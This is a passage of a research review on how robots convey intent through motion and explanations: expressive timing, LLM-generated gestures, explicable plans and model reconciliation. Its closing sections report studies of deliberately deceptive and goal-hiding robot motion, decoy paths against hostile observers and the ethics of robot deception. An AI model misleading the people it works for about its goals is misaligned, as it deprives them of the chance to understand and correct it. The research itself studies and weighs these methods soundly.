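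Drawing back before moving forward, as cartoon characters do, can delay people's understanding of where a robot is going. In *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong had 85 people watch clips of a virtual drone and pause each one when they thought they knew where it was going. Early correct answers scored highest. The drone flew with or without anticipation, curved paths, and slow in and slow out. Across all the clips, slow in and slow out raised the score (p = .009), while anticipation lowered it (p < .001). With anticipation, the drone first flew backward by 30 percent of the distance it had to cover, which took time and pointed the wrong way. None of the three techniques significantly improved accuracy for any single maneuver.

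Szafir and colleagues then flew a real drone in front of 24 people, once without modifications and once with the best-scoring change for most maneuvers near people and objects. People preferred the modified flight (p = .001) and found it more natural (p = .032) and safer (p = .033). The researchers do not report whether it also helped people tell where the drone was going.

Slow in and slow out made no detectable difference to how people rated a ground robot. In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2020) had 38 people clear cups from tables in a house with Fetch, a mobile robot. The robot made two rounds with ordinary linear acceleration and two with slow in and slow out. To keep attention off the motion, the researchers told participants they were studying how the robot took the cups. Ratings of human likeness, liveliness, likeability, intelligence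 and safety did not differ significantly between the two kinds of motion. Average liveliness was 2.88 out of 5 with linear acceleration and 2.87 with slow in and slow out.

The comparison was imperfect. The navigation software classified the robot as stuck, and turned it on the spot, in 17 of the 76 slow-in-slow-out rounds but only 4 of the 76 linear ones. Fetch's momentum also smoothed its starts and stops in the linear rounds. Still, people busy with a task may not notice a subtle change of speed that they would notice when asked to study a video.

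### What timing alone conveys

Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, kept an arm's path fixed and changed only how fast it moved along it. The arm carried a cup to a handover, slowly or quickly, with or without a pause, and with one of five patterns of speed changes. This gave 20 timings. The researchers first asked 61 people open questions, to avoid suggesting answers. People described the arm with words such as "smooth", "careful" and "hesitant", and mostly guessed that the cup held water or nothing. Two further experiments, with 40 people each, measured these impressions on seven-point scales:

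| Change in timing | Robot's confidence | Robot's competence | Weight of the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster overall | Higher | No clear change | Lighter |
| With a pause | Lower | Lower | No clear change |
| More changes of speed | Lower | Lower | No clear change |

A pause reduced apparent confidence more than slow motion did. Among the patterns with speed changes, starting fast and then slowing down made the best impression. Participants often commented that the arm was slowing down for a smoother handover.

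To explain these impressions, Zhou and colleagues use the usual observer model, with a hidden state such as the cup's weight in place of the goal. For weight, the cost is

C = a · duration + m · (sum of the hand's speeds at the waypoints)

where m is the cup's mass and a sets how much finishing sooner matters. Moving fast is costlier with a heavy cup, because the cup would be harder to stop. Suppose the arm can take 2 seconds, with speeds that add up to 5, or 4 seconds, with speeds that add up to 2.5. With a = 1, both timings cost 6 for a cup of 0.8 kilograms. For a cup of 0.5 kilograms, the fast timing costs 4.5 and the slow one 5.25. If the rationality coefficient k is 4 and the observer initially considers the two weights equally likely, slow motion raises her belief in the heavier cup to 0.91, and fast motion lowers it to 0.34.

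For confidence, the observer assumes that the robot keeps looking around as it moves, and sees better when it moves slowly:

C = a · duration + 1 / (final precision)

final precision = starting precision + Σ (time step) · s / (1 + r · speed)

Precision is the inverse of the variance in the robot's belief, s is the quality of its observations when it is still, and r sets how much movement reduces that quality. Suppose a pause adds 0.5 to the precision. This lowers the second part of the cost by 1 if the robot starts with a precision of 0.5, but by only 0.33 if it starts with a precision of 1. An unsure robot gains more from pausing, so a pause suggests that the robot is unsure.

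The models' predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.93 for weight and 0.86 for confidence. A third model, which penalizes jerky motion, reached 0.90 for naturalness. Each correlation is based on eight timings, and the researchers chose the models' settings to fit those same ratings. Fitting random ratings in the same way gave correlations of only 0.18 to 0.30, so the fitting does not by itself explain the higher correlations. Participants in these experiments did not watch any timings generated by the models.

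People inferred the cup's weight from the arm's speed, even though the arm didn't need to move differently with a heavier cup. A robot that moves slowly for safety may therefore make an empty cup look full, and one that stops because its computer is slow may look unsure of what to do.

### Generating expressive motion

Animators cannot design every movement a robot might need in someone's home, so researchers have used language models to generate them. *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that prompts GPT-4 in several steps. For example, when a person walks past a robot that cannot speak, the model first describes what a human would do, such as make eye contact and nod. It then translates this into actions the robot can perform, such as turning its head and turning on a light strip, and writes the code.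 Users can ask for changes in ordinary language. When the researchers asked for code without the earlier steps, all five attempts at saying "excuse me" and all five at following a person failed.

In an online study, 30 people rated videos of ten behaviors, each in a version generated by this method and a version made by a professional animator. After one user had given feedback on the generated versions, two were rated significantly better than the animator's on at least one question and two significantly worse. In a second study, 24 people rated versions designed to imitate the animator's, and again two were significantly better and two significantly worse. These results don't show that the method is as good as an animator, and equivalence tests did not find the two versions of any behavior equivalent. The ratings also covered how well people thought they understood the robot, which, as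 with the PR2, may differ from how well they actually understood it.

Hielscher and colleagues use a model that chooses gestures from a library and sets the parameters for each animation principle. The model takes text, sound and video as input, so a knock at the door can make the robot turn and greet the visitor. Participants judged these movements a better fit for the situation than unmodified gestures or simple movement commands. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a language model on ratings that 250 people gave over five rounds. They rated gestures by the humanoid robot Pepper for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and the model learned to produce the kinds they preferred.

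Apple's lamp-like robot has no face or hands. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, describe its motion as maximizing

F + γ · E

where F rewards reaching the goal, E rewards expression, and γ sets how much expression counts. In practice, researchers and animators designed the movements by hand. If someone points to a place beyond the lamp's reach, the functional version stretches toward it, stops, and states the error. The expressive version hesitates, strains, looks back at the person and shakes its head before speaking.

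Twenty-one people from within the company watched videos of six tasks and rated the expressive versions 56 out of 100 on average and the functional ones 29. The comparison favored expression in some tasks. When the lamp played music, for instance, the expressive version danced and the functional one did not move. In the three practical tasks, expression did not significantly improve ratings of intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact. Some viewers found the lamp less predictable when it provided light for a photograph.

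### Seeming alive and being informative

The lamp's formula resembles the weighted one for legible motion, but Hu and colleagues propose measuring E by people's impressions, such as trust, engagement and a sense of connection, rather than by whether they infer the robot's goal. A movement can score well on these measures without showing what the robot is doing. *Invisible Strings* mentions a study in which people liked working with a robot that appeared to breathe, although breathing doesn't indicate a robot's goal.

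By Bayes' rule, a movement is evidence of a state only if the robot makes it more often in that state than in others. Suppose a robot pauses before 80 percent of its reaches when it is unsure and 20 percent when it is sure. If both states are equally likely, seeing a pause should raise an observer's estimate of the probability that the robot is unsure from 0.5 to 0.8. If a designer then adds pauses to half of the reaches that had none, to make the robot look thoughtful, it will pause before 90 percent of unsure reaches and 60 percent of sure ones. A pause should now raise the estimate only to 0.6, but an observer who doesn't know about the added pauses will still put it at 0.8.

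Leaving expression out does not solve this problem. Bector and colleagues point out that a robot that always moves in the same way may look more certain than it is. The robot's actual state has to control the expression. In Mahadevan and colleagues' system, a simulated four-legged robot can lower its body and flash red lights to show that it has made a mistake, but it does so because it is prompted to. The display would inform a person only if it started when the robot detected a real mistake.

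Recognition tests are more demanding than ratings, but neither can show whether the emotion a robot expresses corresponds to anything in the robot. *PAMoR* (2026) has a humanoid robot perform seven actions, such as walking and clapping, in the style of eight emotions, and asks people to name the emotion. Because every action appears with every emotion, people have to judge from how the robot moves. Random guesses would be right one time in eight. A high score would show only that people recognize the intended emotion.

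An accurate signal can also fail if the person misunderstands the robot's body. The lamp in Hu and colleagues' study has a camera in its head, but one viewer assumed it didn't, and so thought the movement looked fake when the lamp turned its head to look at some notes.

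## Explicable plans and explanations that correct the observer's model

A person can know a robot's goal, follow its every movement and still think it is doing something wrong. The mobile robot Fetch, for example, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, because it could otherwise topple over. Someone who asks it to take a block to another room might expect it only to pick up the block, drive there and put the block down, so tucking in its arm would look pointless to her.

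Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, use this example to show how such misunderstandings come from a difference between two models. A model here consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the robot's possible actions, with the conditions, effects and cost of each. The robot plans with its own model, M_R. The person judges the plan by her idea of that model, M_H. If C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in model M, a plan π is the best one for the robot but looks wrong to her when

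C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R) but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

If every action costs 1, Fetch's plan costs 4 in both models. In M_R no plan costs less, but in M_H the plan without the tuck costs only 3. The robot can deal with this mismatch by changing its plan or her model.

### Planning to meet expectations

In explicable planning, the robot changes its plan. It looks for the plan with the lowest value of

cost to the robot + α · distance from the plan the person expects

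where α sets how much her expectations count. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe several ways to measure the distance. One is the plan's extra cost in M_H, which is 1 for Fetch. Another is the share of actions that the two plans do not have in common, which is one in four.

The plan she expects might make Fetch fall over, so the robot has to choose among plans that work in M_R. The planner also can't stop at the first good plan it finds, because a single action can make a plan look better or worse. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a car turns left into a parking space and parks, and nothing looks odd until it then switches on its left indicator.

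Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, developed a method that needs no explicit M_H. They assume that people understand a plan by labeling each action with a task, such as "collect" or "store". If a rover returns for no apparent reason to the square it just left, that action gets no label. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get a label. The method uses labeled examples to train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence partly by its neighbors. The model's predictions then guide the planner.

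They tested the method with a robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked the same to people, but the heavy ones took the robot more effort to lift, so its cheapest plan sometimes involved extra moves to avoid lifting them. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight towers and labeled the actions:

| | Cheapest plan | Explicable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people could assign to the task | 77.8% | 97.3% |
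| How comprehensible the plan was, out of 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Both differences were significant (p < .001). But Zhang and colleagues picked towers for which the optimal plan was likely to look strange, so the average benefit across all towers would be smaller. In a separate simulation with a rover, plans that took expectations into account were 0.4 to 12 percent longer. The learned model was fairly crude in that simulation, and its predicted scores were generally between half and one and a half times the true ones.

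### Explicable, legible and predictable plans

Explicability concerns an observer who has one model of the robot, which may be wrong. Legibility, as Sreedharan and colleagues use the term for plans, concerns an observer who is considering several possible models, usually with different goals. A legible plan helps her tell which model is right. Predictability depends on how many ways of finishing the plan she still considers possible after seeing the beginning.

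Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach a square two steps to the right and two steps up. Six routes tie for shortest, so all six are explicable. If the robot goes right twice, only one of them remains, and an observer can predict the rest of the path. If it goes right and then up, two remain. Conversely, an observer might be able to predict every step of a roundabout route without understanding why the robot chose it.

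These terms can be confusing because researchers use "predictability" differently. Dragan and Srinivasa use it for a match with what someone who knows the goal expects, which is closest to explicability here. Zhang and colleagues use it for how easily people can tell which task comes next, and compare it to legibility in work on motion. Plans also need a more detailed observer model than motion does. For motion, the robot can often assume that people expect short paths, although this assumption failed for the viewers who expected HERB to swing its hand out. For a plan, the robot needs a model of what the person thinks each action requires and does.

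### Correcting the observer's model

The robot can also keep its plan and explain it. Older planning software explained a plan only in terms of its own model. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) points out that such explanations may be useless to someone who doesn't know how the robot represents its task. In model reconciliation, the robot instead looks for differences between M_R and M_H that account for the observer's confusion, and tells her about them.

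Suppose a robot in a damaged building has to photograph a room, and its commander outside follows it on an old map. There are three ways to the room:

| Route | What the robot knows | What the commander thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Rubble blocks it; 10 minutes to drive plus 20 to clear the rubble | Open, 10 minutes |
| Side passage | The door is open, but the floor has collapsed | 14 minutes long, but a locked door makes it unusable |
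| Detour | Open, 18 minutes | Open, 18 minutes |

The robot's best plan is the detour, but she expects it to take the corridor. The models differ in three facts: the rubble, the collapsed floor and the open door. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish several kinds of explanation:

- A complete explanation makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's corrected model. Telling her all three facts would do this.
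- A minimal complete explanation is the shortest one that does so. Here it is "Rubble blocks the corridor", because the detour is then the fastest route she knows of.
- A monotonic explanation stays complete whatever other differences she learns about later. If she knows only about the rubble and then hears that the door is open, the side passage will look like a 14-minute route and the detour will look wrong again. The shortest monotonic explanation therefore mentions both the rubble and the collapsed floor.

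An explanation that covered only the actions in the plan would not help, because she is already right about the detour.

To find a minimal complete explanation, the software starts from M_H and corrects one fact, then two, and so on. After each change, it works out the best plan in the corrected model, and it stops when the robot's plan is as good as any other. To find a monotonic explanation, it starts from M_R and puts the person's mistakes back in. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that, in any combination, never make the plan look wrong, and explains the rest. In the example, she can safely keep believing that the door is locked.

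With n differences there are up to 2ⁿ models to check, and each check means solving a planning problem. On four block-stacking problems with three differences, Chakraborti and colleagues' search for minimal complete explanations took between 2 and 19 seconds. With ten differences, it took from 48 seconds to almost two hours. In another set of block-stacking problems, these explanations needed only two or three facts out of ten, while monotonic ones needed three to five. In delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five facts. The researchers created the person's models by deleting random parts of the robot's, so real misunderstandings may give different results.

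Keeping an explanation short also means deliberately leaving some of the observer's mistakes uncorrected. The commander now accepts the detour, but if she has heard only about the rubble, she could still send a rescuer with a key into the side passage.

### When to conform and when to explain

Sreedharan and colleagues combine the two approaches by adding the cost of the plan, the cost of explaining it, and a penalty for whatever still looks wrong afterward. In the example, let e be the cost, in minutes, of telling the commander about the rubble, and let p be the penalty for each minute by which the route looks too long to her.

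| What the robot does | Driving and clearing | Looks too long by | Total if p = 1 | Total if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the corridor and clears it | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Takes the detour in silence | 18 | 8 | 26 | 34 |
| Takes the detour and explains | 18 | 0 | 18 + e | 18 + e |

If a message counts as 2 minutes of delay, the robot should explain whether p is 1 or 2. If it counts as 15, because the radio link is poor or the commander is busy with another emergency, the robot should stay silent and take the detour if p = 1 or clear the corridor if p = 2. Explaining is the better choice when the message counts as less than 8 minutes at p = 1, or less than 12 at p = 2. A monotonic explanation needs two facts. If each counts as 5 minutes, the total is 28 minutes, which is worse than the silent detour at p = 1 but better than clearing the corridor at p = 2.

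The table assumes that clearing the corridor looks normal to her. If she wonders why the robot has stopped for 20 minutes in a corridor that is open on her map, it may have to explain the rubble anyway. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a similar case with a real Fetch robot. The route its commander expected was impassable, so even the plan closest to her expectations required some laborious clearing and one correction to her map. The robot's optimal plan used a newly opened passage and required three corrections.

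Their planner searches for the plan and the explanation together, and requires the plan to look optimal once the person has heard the explanation. They report these averages for the maps they showed to people:

| Plan | Facts to explain | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| The one people expect | 0 | 16 |

By these figures, the balanced plan has the lowest total cost when explaining a fact costs between 2 and 7.5 units. Below that range, the robot should follow its lowest-cost plan and explain it. Above that range, it should do what people expect. The averages come from different sets of maps, so these limits are only a rough guide. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) shows a similar switch on a single map. When the cost of a message rose from 1 to 100, with most actions costing 10, the robot switched to a route that did not require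 explaining the state of a door, though it still had to report a blocked path.

A robot's actions can also replace some explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that if people see a robot open a door, it doesn't need to tell them that the door was unlocked. This works only if they are watching, and it comes too late for a commander who has to approve the plan in advance.

### What explanations people gave and accepted

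Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested these ideas with simulated search-and-rescue maps. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and each explained 12 plans. For each plan, they saw the true map and a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated one to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal.

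Twelve participants had no other instructions and mostly corrected every difference. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal complete ones. People can produce such explanations, but in this study they usually did so only when asked to be brief. Correcting everything took little effort because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit. Participants generally agreed that corrections were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the plan's cost with that of other routes.

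In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw 12 maps, each with a plan, and had to say whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for requesting an explanation and none for skipping a map. The researchers also warned them of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible.

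People who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly whether the robot's plan was optimal, and most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. For minimal complete explanations and full lists of differences, the correct answer was always "optimal", so someone who trusted the robot blindly would have got every answer right. Accuracy on these is therefore limited evidence that people used the information. A third kind of explanation covered only the actions in the plan and did not always prove that the plan was optimal. People mostly judged those plans correctly too, which is better evidence. The accuracy figures include only people who asked for an explanation, so they don't show how well people would have done without one.

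Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan was already optimal on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests to the game's penalties and the effort of checking a route. The counts behind this comparison are unclear, because 27 people with 12 maps each would give 324 cases, but the paper lists 447. Still, the result suggests a gap in the theory, which assumes that people can find the best plan in their own model as reliably as a computer. Someone who can't may need help comparing routes even when her map is right.

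### When the robot does not know the observer's model

The main objection to these methods is that the robot has to know M_H. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues gave M_H to the software in the same planning language as the robot's own model. That is reasonable when a robot and its commander start with the same map and only the robot sees what has changed. But in a home kitchen, nobody has written down what the user thinks the robot can do. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows M_H, because describing a whole mental model would burden the user.

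A robot that is unsure what the person believes can plan for several possible models. If it is unsure about four of her beliefs, she could have any of 16 models. Sreedharan and colleagues show how to find one explanation that works for all of them by checking only two, the model in which the uncertain beliefs make the task as easy as possible and the one in which they make it as hard as possible. This works because a plan that is optimal in the easiest model and workable in the hardest is optimal in all of them.

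Such an explanation may tell her things she already knows. The robot can instead ask, "Are you aware that this path has collapsed?" and explain only if she says no. But *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) warns that covering many possible models can require a large number of questions or a lot of information.

Its own solution is to train software on other people's reactions. The software predicts whether each step of a plan will make sense to someone who has received certain messages, then looks for the set of messages that makes every step acceptable and takes the least effort to communicate. This avoids writing down M_H, but it works only if the new user thinks much like those people. Her model may also change while she watches the robot. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) therefore replaces the fixed M_H with a belief about her model that the robot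 updates as she sees more of its behavior. Someone who has often seen Fetch tuck in its arm will probably expect it to do so again.

A language model could also stand in for the observer. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, examine this idea with scenes in which a Fetch robot moves to one side to show where it is going. In one version, the robot wears a label that reads "Not a Legible robot" in print too small for the observer to read, so the model would have to ignore the label. In another, the observer's view is too blurred for her to judge the robot's behavior, and the model would have to withhold judgment too.

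Finally, the person can tell the robot what she expected. If the commander asks, "Why not the corridor?", the robot only has to show that the detour is better than the corridor, and doesn't need to guess what else she believes.

### Explanations in conversation

If the person doesn't ask, the robot has to decide when to explain itself. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) proposes that it explain an action that people would not expect from their instructions, from actions that usually go together, or from what they have seen before. For example, if a robot clearing up a kitchen unexpectedly heads for the dishwasher, it should explain that it is going to open the dishwasher, which is closed. The robot then treats this sequence as familiar and does not explain it again.

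The robot may also be the one that is wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which either the person or the robot can start a conversation. The robot does so by asking about something the person did that it had not expected. A language model then determines whether the person or the robot is missing a fact. If the person is missing one, the robot tells her the fact and asks her to repeat it in her own words. Moorman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but report no results.

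Besch and colleagues built a system of this kind for an arm on a wheelchair. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model matches her words to the robot's records and checks four things in turn:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Can it perform the action after all?
3. Has it located the object in the room?
4. Is a condition missing, such as having to hold a bottle before pouring from it?

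If none of these accounts for the problem, the system concludes that the robot has not been trained for the action. The robot never needs a full description of M_H, because the user's question reveals the relevant part. If she asks about a "greenish cup" that the camera has missed, the robot learns that she thinks it can see the cup. She can also disagree with the explanation. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because it is already open, she can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system corrects the robot's record. If the robot can't see an object, the system can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

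Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, three times each. It correctly explained every case of a missing object and 79 percent of cases of a missing condition. Its suggestions for finding a missing object were right 78 percent of the time. A vision-language model that saw the same images but not the robot's records did considerably worse. Many of the system's mistakes came from odd names in those records. Its language model sometimes took the kitchen cabinet for a bag because the cabinet was listed under an IKEA product name. With a short dictionary of such names, accuracy for missing conditions rose to 92 percent.

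These figures average the grades given by one of the researchers and by the language model that wrote the answers, though the two agreed closely. No users took part, so the tests don't show whether people would understand the explanations or notice a wrong one. The system also assumes that the user is right when she corrects the robot. If she says a closed microwave is open, the system overwrites a correct record, and the arm may try to put a bowl in while the door is shut.

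## Deceptive and deliberately ambiguous motion

A robot that can calculate which motion reveals its goal can also calculate which motion hides it. The observer model stays the same, but the planner now looks for the path that makes her belief in the true goal as low as possible. In the two-cup example, suppose the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup but first moves its hand to (−1, 1), directly in front of the left-hand one:

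| Path to the right-hand cup | Extra length | Belief in that cup, one unit forward | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible, through (1, 1) | 7% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Straight | 0% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Ambiguous, up the middle to (0, 3) | 7% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Deceptive, through (−1, 1) | 22% | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The deceptive motion adds three times as much distance as the legible one here, because the hand has to come back across the table. It also stops misleading the observer before it ends. The hand crosses the middle line after 64 percent of its path, and by then the probability the observer assigns to the right-hand cup is back to 0.5.

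In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) point out that with two possible goals, deception takes more effort the easier it is to be legible. For example, if the left cup were behind the robot's hand, the hand would have to start by moving backward to deceive.

### Three ways to hide a goal

Dragan and colleagues first asked six people and a senior animation designer to draw deceptive paths for a dot. In scenes with two goals, 67 percent of the six people's paths exaggerated the motion toward the wrong goal, 14 percent switched back and forth between the goals, 5 percent stayed ambiguous, and 7 percent went to the wrong goal first.

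The researchers then wrote the three main strategies as objectives for the gradient method that produces legible motion:

- Exaggerating: maximize ∫ P(G_decoy) dt, where G_decoy is a false goal.
- Switching: maximize ∫ P(σ(t)) dt, where σ(t) is the goal to suggest at time t. By default this is the decoy in the first and third quarters of the motion and the true goal in the others.
- Staying ambiguous: minimize ∫ |P(G*) − P(G_other)| dt, which keeps the two goals equally likely for as long as possible.

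Each P is the observer's belief after seeing the motion so far. With two goals, exaggerating is the opposite of legibility, except that it doesn't give extra weight to early moments. With more goals, the robot also has to choose a decoy, and finding the best one quickly is still an open problem.

### Whom the motion deceived

An online study with 313 people compared the three strategies. Each person watched part of one path and guessed the dot's goal. Exaggerating deceived people most, as the observer model had predicted. Staying ambiguous came second and switching third, and all the differences were significant (p < .0001). However, many people who saw the ambiguous path were sure that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, although it was moving straight up the middle.

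In another study of 234 people, the planner's exaggerated path deceived viewers about as well as the animator's. One of the six amateurs had the dot circle the wrong goal as if hovering, and this path deceived people for longer than either of the other two. The planner has to start turning early to keep its paths smooth, and near the end of its path 65 percent of viewers named the right goal.

The method also worked on HERB's arm in a study with 120 participants. Those it deceived often said that the first movement would have been inefficient for reaching the other bottle, which is the kind of reasoning the model assumes. A few people guessed correctly from the start because they misunderstood how the arm worked.

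### Trust after a deception

Dragan and colleagues tested how people react to deceptive motion by having 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before the robot did. After reaching directly in two practice rounds, the robot made a deceptive reach. Seven players thought it had deceived them on purpose. Three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons, and two thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand.

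Ratings of the robot as an opponent rose (p < .001) and trust in it fell (p < .01). One player's trust did not fall, because the robot had broken no rule. Others said they trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them. According to the article's discussion, deception also significantly raised ratings of intelligence, but the article's own test gives p = .11. No comparison group played a further honest round, so some of these changes may come from playing a real round after practice.

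### Ambiguity without deception

Leaving an observer unsure is different from making her confident of something false, though research on deceptive planning often counts any motion that hides a goal as deceptive. After one unit of the ambiguous path, the observer still gives each cup a probability of one half, as she did at the start, so she has learned nothing about the robot's goal but has not been wrong about it either.

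Ambiguous motion can be useful when a robot has not yet committed to one of two goals, or when it has but should keep its goal private, for example when it brings medicine to one of two neighboring rooms and there are people in the corridor. Shi and colleagues' adjustable diffusion model can produce such motion at its most ambiguous setting.

Yammanuru and colleagues describe a planning framework by Kulkarni and colleagues that defines privacy precisely. The robot orders its actions so that what an observer sees remains consistent with at least k possible goals. In a cooperative setting, the framework instead limits the number of possible goals to at most j.

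But even private motion can mislead. An observer who sees the robot move up the middle may wrongly conclude that it hasn't chosen a goal yet. The online study showed that she may also become confident of a goal that the motion didn't suggest.

### One path for several observers

A robot may want a colleague to recognize its goal but not a stranger in the same room. Yammanuru and colleagues give each observer a weight M between −1 and 1, positive for those who should understand the motion and negative for those who should not. The robot looks for the path with the highest value of

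Σ M · Legibility + Σ |M| · (1 − Legibility)

The first sum covers the friendly observers and the second covers the hostile ones. Each legibility score counts only the part of the path that the given observer can see, so the robot can use differences between the observers' views.

For hostile observers, the planner has two strategies. It can move toward a decoy while they are watching, or it can avoid the area they can see. These are the legibility scores from three simulated scenes:

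| Scene | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping views, weights 1 and −1 | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly view inside the hostile one, weights 1 and −0.25 | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile view inside the friendly one, weights 0.25 and −1 | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
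| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

In the first scene, avoidance worked best because the robot could pass through the friendly observer's view without entering the hostile one's. The score of 0 somewhat overstates the result, because the software gives every goal a probability of zero when an observer sees nothing, whereas a real person could still guess.

In the other two scenes, the planned path was about equally legible to both observers. This is unavoidable when they see the same motion and interpret it in the same way. The objective then reduces to (M_friendly − |M_hostile|) · Legibility plus a constant, so the robot can only favor the observer with the larger weight. To inform only one of them, it would need a private channel, such as a message to the colleague's phone.

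In the second scene, the planner produced a decoy path that was less legible to the friendly observer than the straight path, even though she was weighted four times as heavily as the other observer. By the stated objective, the straight path scores 0.57 and the planned path 0.54. This mismatch may arise because the planner optimizes a slightly different function, which rewards belief in the decoy.

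The evaluation involved no people. It also assumed that the robot knows what each observer can see and which side each observer is on, and that neither changes.

### Deception by accident

A robot can produce deceptive motion without a deceptive objective. A functional planner may happen to send the hand through (−1, 1) on its way to the right-hand cup, and the observer would be just as wrong as if the robot had planned to mislead her. In Dragan's tea-making experiment, one participant said the robot's functional motion "tricked me".

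Dragan points out that a robot able to plan deceptive motion can also measure accidental deception and avoid it. Before moving, the robot could calculate the probability that an observer would assign to its true goal along the planned path. If that probability fell below, say, 0.3, the robot could choose another path, or announce its goal first if an obstacle left no alternative. The observer model doesn't account for a person's viewpoint or her ideas about the arm, so this check would miss a path that misleads her for either reason.

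### When robots may deceive

The case for robot deception is strongest in play, where being fooled is part of the fun. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that imitates street vendors who keep pulling an ice cream cone away from the customer. Each of the 90 people in the analysis received a cone-shaped object once directly and once after five tricks, without having been told to expect any tricks.

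People found the deceptive handover more enjoyable and engaging, but they trusted the robot less and felt less safe (all p < .001). The duration of the tricks made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that such tricks could suit entertainment, hospitality and shops, but probably not healthcare, transport or industrial work. The tricks involved fast movements close to people's hands, which could have made participants feel less safe even without deception.

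According to Georgia Tech, the roboticists Wagner and Arkin set two conditions for a robot to use deception in security settings. The robot must be in conflict with the other party, and it must benefit from deceiving them. They tested the idea in 20 games of hide-and-seek between two robots. An assistive robot normally fails the first condition because it is supposed to pursue the person's goals.

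Deception in care differs in that it is meant to benefit the person deceived. Shim, in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (human-robot interaction), argues that robot deception may have benefits because people gain many advantages from deceiving. But deception that benefits the deceiver may not benefit the person deceived. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed 16 studies and found some deception meant to benefit the deceiver and some meant to benefit the person deceived. In one study, a robot reacted with happy surprise to older people's performance on a task even when they had made several mistakes. The review mentions possible gains in rehabilitation and reassurance, but also the risks that older people become too dependent on a robot or attached to it on false grounds.

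The review also covers a disagreement about what matters morally. Danaher classifies deception by what the robot misrepresents, and treats hiding its intentions or programming as a separate category. Sætra gives more weight to what happens to the person deceived. On that view, an accidental detour toward the wrong cup deserves attention too. The reviewers argue that a robot can only be an instrument of deception, so the people who develop it are responsible.

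One proposed compromise is to make well-meant deception detectable. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues suggest that robots should show seemingly involuntary signs when they deceive, as people sometimes do. They propose testing this in a game with students. But most such signs are unreliable even in people. They don't protect a person who misses them, and the deception no longer works if she always recognizes them.

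*Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI*, a workshop at the 2026 IEEE RO-MAN robotics conference, argued for controlled deception that helps people, while acknowledging that it remains controversial. The argument is weakest for the motion of an assistive arm, because hiding the goal from the user at the joystick would take away their chance to correct the arm, even if the deception were meant to help.

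### What a suspicious observer can still infer

Suppose the observer knows that the robot deceives her in a share ℓ of its reaches, by moving as it would if it wanted the other cup. When its hand passes through (1, 1), her belief in the right-hand cup should be

(1 − ℓ) · 0.95 + ℓ · 0.05

Her belief is 0.86 at ℓ = 0.1 and 0.73 at ℓ = 0.25. At ℓ = 0.5, she learns nothing about the goal from the motion. If the robot always deceives her, her belief is 0.05, so she can identify the goal as well as she could with an honest robot by assuming the opposite of what its motion suggests.

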